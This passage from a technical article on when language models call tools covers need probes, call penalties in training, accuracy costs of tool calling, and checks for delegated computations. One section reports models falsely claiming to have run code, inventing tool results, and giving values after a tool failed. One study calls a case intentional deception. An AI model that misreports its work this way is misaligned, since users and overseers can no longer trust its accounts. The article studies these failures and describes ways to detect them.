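The researchers then used the need probe's prediction as a measure of what the model "knows" about its own limits. In most of the mistaken decisions, the probe had predicted need correctly but the model's decision didn't match, which they call the *knowing-doing gap*. Low confidence doesn't explain the gap, because many mistakes occurred where the probe was almost certain. At the last token in the late layers, where the network settles on its next token, the directions for need and for calling a tool were nearly at right angles, so the signal for need seems to have little direct influence on the call.

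The word "knowing" is too strong. Cheng and colleagues trained the probe to predict need, so a good probe will usually be right, and nearly all the remaining mistakes will then count as failures to act. The same pattern would appear if the network held clues, such as the length of the expression, and only the probe had learned what they imply for accuracy. Many directions can separate the same examples about equally well, so the right angle between two of them is weak evidence. The experiments do establish that a classifier requiring little compute can often predict when a tool is needed better than the model's own behaviour does, which is enough to build a remedy on.

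### Prompts, reasoning first and probes

The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. Sun and colleagues compared several wordings, an instruction to reason about whether a tool is necessary before acting, and a method that uses their probe. In the probe method, the host starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", or one that announces a tool call, depending on the probe's prediction. The model then continues from there. A threshold sets how readily the system calls for a tool. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on 2,250 tasks:

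| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available, no instruction about using it | 93.7% | 2,211 |
| "Only if necessary" | 93.5% | 2,175 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | 77.3% | 1,020 |
| Reason first | 92.0% | 1,589 |
| Reason first and use sparingly | 85.5% | 1,034 |
| Probe, lower threshold | 94.1% | 1,509 |
| Probe, medium threshold | 92.4% | 1,227 |

Telling the model to call the tool only when necessary changed almost nothing. Telling it that calls were expensive halved the number of calls but lowered accuracy by 16 points, because the model also stopped making calls it needed. Having the model reason first was a reasonable compromise for this model, but the probe avoided more calls with about the same accuracy.

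Reasoning first sharply reduced the Llama models' accuracy, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, because they wrote that they would use a tool but never produced a valid call. The probe method made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy on average over all six models, but results varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

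Asking a model directly whether it needs a tool doesn't work well either. When Cheng and colleagues asked this as a yes-or-no question, Llama-3.1-8B answered no for all 817 factual questions. Asking also changed Qwen3-8B's decision on 49% of the arithmetic problems, so a test that asks first may not predict what the model does in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues told models the price of each web search and the remaining budget. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent, and when they had to work out the remaining budget themselves, none controlled its spending.

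Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to control tool calls directly. If it predicted that the model needed a tool, they made the model begin a call, and if not, they blocked the marker that opens one. On new arithmetic problems, mistaken decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The reductions were smaller on factual questions, from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama. An earlier probe-based method, MeCo (Li and others, 2025), relied on human annotators or a strong model to decide which questions need a tool, so its labels were the same for every model.

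These figures measure agreement with need, and the final answer depends on gain. Wu and colleagues also let a classifier that reads the network's numbers decide when to call, and their results show how the two can differ:

- On GSM-Hard, it cut Gemma's calls from 94% of the problems to 29% and raised accuracy from 56% to 59%.
- It raised Mistral's calls on the same problems from 5% to 43%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%, because Mistral uses the calculator badly.
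- On the products, it cut GPT-OSS's calls from 61% to 4%, and accuracy fell from 100% to 91%.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict gain directly, with much less success. Need depends only on the model and the question, but predicting gain also requires anticipating the tool's output and whether the model can use it. For pure calculation, a model that uses its calculator reliably does better by always calling it than by following an imperfect predictor.

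Probes also need access to the network's internal numbers, which developers who use a commercial model through an API normally don't have. These developers can instead change the prompt, or have the host force a tool call when it recognises a request as a long calculation.

### Training the decision

A model can be trained to decide for itself when to call a tool. Zeng and colleagues first used *preference training*, which shows a model two answers to the same question and adjusts it to favour one of them. They measured how often each model solved the GSM8K training problems unaided, then built pairs in which the favoured solution made few or no calls and the other made many. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model trained to use an interpreter, and its accuracy on GSM8K test problems rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. Qwen3-8B's calls fell by only 22.7%. Its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.6%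 on GSM8K but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME competition, though this drop may be partly chance because the exam has only thirty problems.

Other attempts to train models to decide when to call a tool have had mixed results. Sun and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 900 or 6,000 examples didn't consistently reduce calls. They also describe work by Xu and others (2025), who trained models to call a tool only when their confidence was low and cut calls by about half on arithmetic and factual questions. The tools always returned the correct answer, which removes most of the ways a real call can go wrong. SMART (Qian and others, 2025), an earlier method for reducing overuse, labeled whether a tool was needed without regard to the model, a limitation it shares with MeCo.

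#### Charging for calls

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt many problems and makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. Zeng and colleagues argue that the usual reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, causes models to overuse tools. If training doesn't penalize calls, then under the cost-benefit rule even a tiny increase in accuracy justifies another call. During such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per competition problem.

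They then added a penalty for tool calls. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and a correct answer with the fewest calls received the full reward of 1. Other correct answers lost 0.05 of that reward for each call, up to a maximum of 16 calls. The penalty reduced the average number of calls from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 for the larger.

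Penalizing each call works well for serial computations if the model has a code interpreter. Thirty calculator calls would incur the maximum penalty of 0.8, while one program that loops thirty times incurs 0.05. The penalty could teach a model to put the loop inside the program, which is also more reliable. But it discourages a second call that checks the first result, so the size of the penalty should reflect how serious a wrong answer would be.

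### Whether the choice follows depth

These experiments show little about whether a model becomes more likely to delegate as a chain of dependent steps gets longer. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested on mathematics problems without separating them by number of steps. About a fifth of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic questions are sums of 16 to 39 numbers, but the results combine them with the short questions. Those sums also don't require a long chain of dependent steps, because a model can add the numbers in pairs.

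The closest test of depth is the part of When2Tool that asks models to follow a procedure. Its code-tracing tasks run from a single print statement to a program that repeatedly halves a number or triples it and adds one, which takes 111 steps from a start of 27. Sun and colleagues combine these tasks with the calculation and fact-finding tasks when they report results by difficulty, so the levels differ in more than depth. Averaged over the six models, unaided accuracy fell from 69% on the easy tasks to 54% on the medium and 16% on the hard ones. For each call per task that it saved, telling models to use tools sparingly lowered accuracy by 11 points on the easy tasks and 32 on the hard ones, so a general instruction to save calls does the most harm on the tasks that most need a tool.

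They also tested chains of three tool calls, each of which needed the result of the one before. With no special instruction, Qwen3-1.7B made 1,180 calls on 450 of these tasks and got 21% right. When the probe method cut its calls to 85, accuracy rose to 59%, so this small model did better working in text than passing results between calls. Llama-3.3-70B had been calling tools too rarely, and the probe method raised its calls from 985 to 1,789 and its accuracy from 62% to 80%. Three dependent calls make a short chain, and the experiment doesn't test whether a model would move a long chain into a single program.

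A developer can test this with generated problems like the running example, at depths of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. Running each problem with no tool, with a forced call and with a free choice shows whether the model starts calling the tool more often at about the depth where the tool becomes more accurate than unaided reasoning. The test matters more if the model was trained on short problems with a penalty for each call, because it may have learned to avoid tools in general. If it still rarely calls the tool on the deep problems, the host should force the call for that type of request.

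## How delegation goes wrong and how to catch it

A delegated computation can fail when the model sets up the problem, uses the tool, or reports the result. Few of these failures produce an error message, so a developer has to look for them.

### A program that solves the wrong problem

Suppose the model writes the running example with a counter:

```
x = 7
n = 0
while n <= 30:
    x = (x * x + 1) % 1009
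    n += 1
print(x)
```

The counter starts at 0 and the loop continues while the counter is at most 30, so the loop runs 31 times. The program prints 759 instead of 887. The interpreter reports success, 759 looks as plausible as 887, and running the program again gives the same result.

The quickest check is to run the program on a case short enough to work out by hand. Three steps from 7 give 50, 483 and 211. With the limit changed from 30 to 3, the program prints 126, the fourth value, so the loop runs one step too many. Printing the counter would also have exposed the mistake, because the counter ends at 31.

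A wrong starting value or a missing condition can be just as hard to see. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how often models recover from such a mistake. Software intercepted a model's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without an error, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points.

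The models did badly even without the change, partly because their prompt named the tools but not the parameters, so the exact figures will not carry over to a better system. Still, the models did not reliably notice that a result belonged to the wrong city. When language models judged the same answers against a short description of the task, the measured rise was only 2.5 points, so having another model read the final answer is a poor check.

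### The cost of the calling format

Working in a tool-calling format can lower accuracy, apart from the interface errors that made Guo and colleagues' models fail 6% to 24% of the deeper permutation puzzles. To measure this "tool-use tax", Zhang and colleagues gave three models a calculator and GSM8K word problems, most of which had added sentences that were on topic but not needed to solve them. For example, a problem about Natalia selling clips might also mention Marcus selling clips to other customers. Each setup in the table adds one component to the previous one, except the last, which replaces the calculator's output with the answer to the whole problem.

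| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Tool-style prompt, no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Calls allowed, but the tool returns a useless placeholder | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Calculator that always returns the problem's right answer | 89.2% | 93.4% | 82.2% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop between the first two rows to the prompt format, the next drop to the calling protocol, and the rise after that to running the tool. For Qwen3-4B, these changes are −0.6, −54.2 and +21.4 points, a net loss of 33.4.

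The net loss is sound, but its split into a loss from the protocol and a gain from execution is questionable. A model that calls a calculator and gets a placeholder back has to deal with a broken tool as well as the protocol, which makes both the loss and the gain look larger by the same amount. The effect of the prompt format is easier to isolate, and for Qwen3-32B it accounts for 12.8 of the 15.6 points lost.

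The calculator added little because the models could already do the arithmetic. With a chain of thought, a model also solved 90% to 95% of the problems that it solved with the working calculator but not with the placeholder. The two Qwen models averaged only 1.0 to 1.4 calls per problem, and in 58% to 70% of their failures they stopped before making enough successful calls to finish the calculation. A program would do the whole calculation in one call.

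Distracting text does not explain the loss, although Zhang and colleagues present their result as a weakness under distraction. On the original questions, the calculator lowered accuracy by 17.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 16.4 for Qwen3-32B and 39.8 for Qwen3-4B. On the questions with added text, the average losses were slightly smaller, at 13.2, 15.5 and 31.8 points. Distraction mostly lowered the scores of models working without a tool.

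To recover some of the loss, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier, or gate, to predict whether a model that is about to answer is stopping too early. If so, the host prompts the model for another tool step. On new problems, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the model also had to reflect on each calculator result. That recovers about three quarters of the gap to a chain of thought. The best version of the gate recovered 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini. All three models were still more accurate when they worked without the calculator.

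Training may reduce the harm that tool calls cause. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that learn to crop and zoom into images, and found that training reduced this harm more reliably than it taught the models to correct their own failures. A developer can detect the harm by running the same shallow problems with and without the tool. A third run, with the tool-style prompt but no tool, shows whether the prompt's wording causes it.

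### Reasoning that shrinks to what the code can test

A model can also run correct code, give the right answer and still have no good argument for it. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this *Tool-Induced Myopia*. One of their problems asks for the minimum of

a/(b³ + 4) + b/(c³ + 4) + c/(d³ + 4) + d/(a³ + 4)

where the variables are non-negative and add up to 4. With an interpreter, a model tried several patterns and some random points, never found a value below 2/3, and gave that as the answer. It is right, but the search tested only some of infinitely many cases.

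The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model had judged code useful but insufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%. o4-mini gained the most, 19.3 points, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.3 points.

They then judged the reasoning in three ways, using only solutions with the right final answer:

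- GPT-5 compared a model's solutions with and without the tool and chose the better reasoned one. It preferred the solution without the tool 52.4% of the time on average.
- GPT-5 counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. The share was 45.9% without the tool and 48.8% with it.
- A smaller model trained to find wrong steps scored each solution. The average score was 76.7% without the tool and 71.1% with it.

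These average differences are modest and don't hold for every model. GPT-5 preferred the tool-assisted reasoning of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most. The second measure also penalises valid solutions that take a different approach from the reference. If the researchers scored each version on all the problems it solved, the tool-assisted version would also be scored on the extra problems it solved, which may be harder and make any reasoning look worse.

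Comparing only problems that a model solved both with and without the interpreter avoids that last difficulty. When the models used the interpreter, GPT-5 found more logical errors in the solutions of all seven, by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points, more unsupported assumptions in six, and fewer arithmetic errors in four. The reasoning therefore probably does get somewhat worse. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 of the most suspicious solutions and found the problem in 54.3%, but that figure doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary answers.

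None of this matters much when the program carries out the whole definition of the answer. The loop in the running example fully justifies 887, and a written derivation would only add chances for error. These issues do matter when the answer is a claim about all cases and the code has tested only some, or when someone will rely on the explanation. A search that misses the best case can also make the final answer wrong.

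Phrases such as "one numerically finds" or "systematic checks show" are a warning sign that a model has replaced a derivation with code output, though Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that stronger models often do this without announcing it. The check is to ask which cases the program covered. If it did not cover all of them, the model has to prove the rest or call the answer a conjecture.

The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 then preferred GPT-4.1's reasoning in 52.7% of comparisons, up from 45.6%, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Preference training raised the preference rate to 58.2% and left accuracy at 27.6%, almost unchanged from the original 27.0%.

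### Skill that may fade in training

If a tool is always available during training and the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing rewards a model for staying able to work without it. Zeng and colleagues showed that this kind of training makes models call tools more and more often, and suggest it may also weaken their unaided reasoning.

Their evidence for the second effect is thin. They counted the problems that each model solved without tools in at least half of eight attempts. By this measure, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B solved 1,234 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and three tool-trained models of the same size solved 1,173, 1,195 and 1,227. At 32 billion parameters, the ordinary model solved 1,274 and the tool-trained one solved 1,270. On 60 AIME competition problems, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model solved nine, and the tool-trained ones solved one, four and ten. Only the drop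 from nine to one on AIME looks like a serious loss, and they did not compare each model with itself before training.

Other training methods seem to avoid the loss. *AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts the reward for tool use to the difficulty of the problem. With tool calls disabled, its model led by up to 4.8 points on the 2024 AIME. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) rewards or penalises each part of a solution separately, so a call that doesn't help counts against the model. On standard benchmarks without tools, its trained models did as well as before training, within evaluation noise.

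A model that loses some unaided skill can still delegate a thirty-step loop, which it could not run reliably in text anyway. The loss matters on short problems, during a tool outage, and when the model has to notice that a tool's result is implausible. A developer who trains a model with tools should therefore measure its accuracy without them before and after training. Warning signs include a drop in that accuracy and continued tool calls when no tool is available. A natural remedy is to include some problems without tools in the training.

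### Reports of work that never happened

Models sometimes claim to have run a computation that they did not run. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, a piece of code and told it to follow the algorithm exactly as written because the answer mattered. They describe the result as intentional deception, visible in the model's chain of thought. The only honest options for a model asked to do exact work without an interpreter are to attempt a long, error-prone calculation or to admit that it cannot do the task.

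Models can also invent results when they have the wrong tool or none. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models on questions that need a particular tool, but gives them no tool or an unrelated one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. It reports that strengthening a model's reasoning makes it invent tool use more often. In a related test by Zeng and colleagues, commercial models avoided irrelevant tools 80.2% of the time and open models 62.5%.

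Gurram tested 13 models with the right tools available and found that they reported results without running any tool call in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was the host software, which accepted a final answer without running the tool request that some models wrote in the same piece of text. The host should stop the model at each request, as in a normal tool call.

People who read only a model's answer can miss failures in delegation. In Gurram's study, three annotators read a description of each task and marked answers right or wrong. A program that checked the calls and recomputed the results disagreed with them on 18 of 85 answers. A review of those 18 supported the program in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the model had run nothing and described a plausible result. Crude text matching can be even less reliable. It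 rated Gemini 2.0 Flash correct 63.4% of the time, while the checking program put the figure at 5.6%.

A model can also run a tool, get nothing usable back and still give a value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions such as the balance of a particular account and forced it to call a tool that was set up to fail. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model gave a value that the result could not support or invented a reason for refusing. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

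A program that prints nothing creates a similar risk. It should raise an error if it has no result, and the host can treat empty output as a failure. Sethi and colleagues also cut the rate of false reports from 14.1% to 0.87% with one extra instruction, which required the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. They tested lookups rather than calculations, but the instruction is easy to adapt.

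### A checking routine

Five checks cover most of these failures, and ordinary software can do much of the work.

1. **Compare the first steps with a calculation by hand.** In the running example, the program should print 50, 483 and 211 as its first three results. The short case has to exercise every rule. For the loan with a late fee, three months are needed, because the fee first applies after the second missed payment.
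2. **Replay a returned sequence from the start.** If a solver returns a list of swaps, a few lines of separate code can apply them to the original list, reject any illegal swap and compare the result with the target. The replay should use the sequence that the user will see, so that it also catches copying errors. It cannot show that no shorter solution exists.
3. **Test invariants, which are facts that must hold at every step or at the end.** On the loan, the opening balance plus interest and fees, minus payments, must equal the closing balance: $2,000 + $66.30 + $25 − $1,000 = $1,091.30.
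4. **Have the model write a second program independently.** It should work in a new conversation, without seeing the first program, and preferably use another method. For the running example, it could combine tables of the rule instead of looping.
5. **Keep the execution log.** The host should save the code, its output and any errors, and check that the number in the answer appears in the output of a successful run. This catches invented results and miscopied ones.

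An invariant can miss a lot, as the running example shows. Every value after the first is a square plus 1, so subtracting 1 must leave a square modulo 1009. A program can test any nonzero remainder by raising it to the power 504 modulo 1009, which gives 1 for squares. If somebody miscopies the fifth value, 742, as 743, the test fails. But if the calculation continues from 743, every later value passes, because applying the rule correctly to a wrong number still gives a square plus 1. The 759 from the loop that ran too long passes for the same reason. The hand check and the second program would both catch that mistake.

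Two programs can still give the same wrong answer if both are based on the same misreading of the question. If a user asks for "the thirtieth value", the model might count the starting 7 as the first, and two programs written that way would both print 801. Only the user can say which count is right, so the model should state the one it used, for example "887 after thirty applications of the rule".

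When a check fails, the system should correct the program or the tool call and run it again. Gurram tested a monitor that used simple rules to withhold suspicious answers. It reduced wrong answers mainly because fewer answers were given, and it did no better than withholding the same number at random.

The interpreter should run isolated from outside systems so that a faulty program cannot delete real files, send messages or change records while someone is still checking it.
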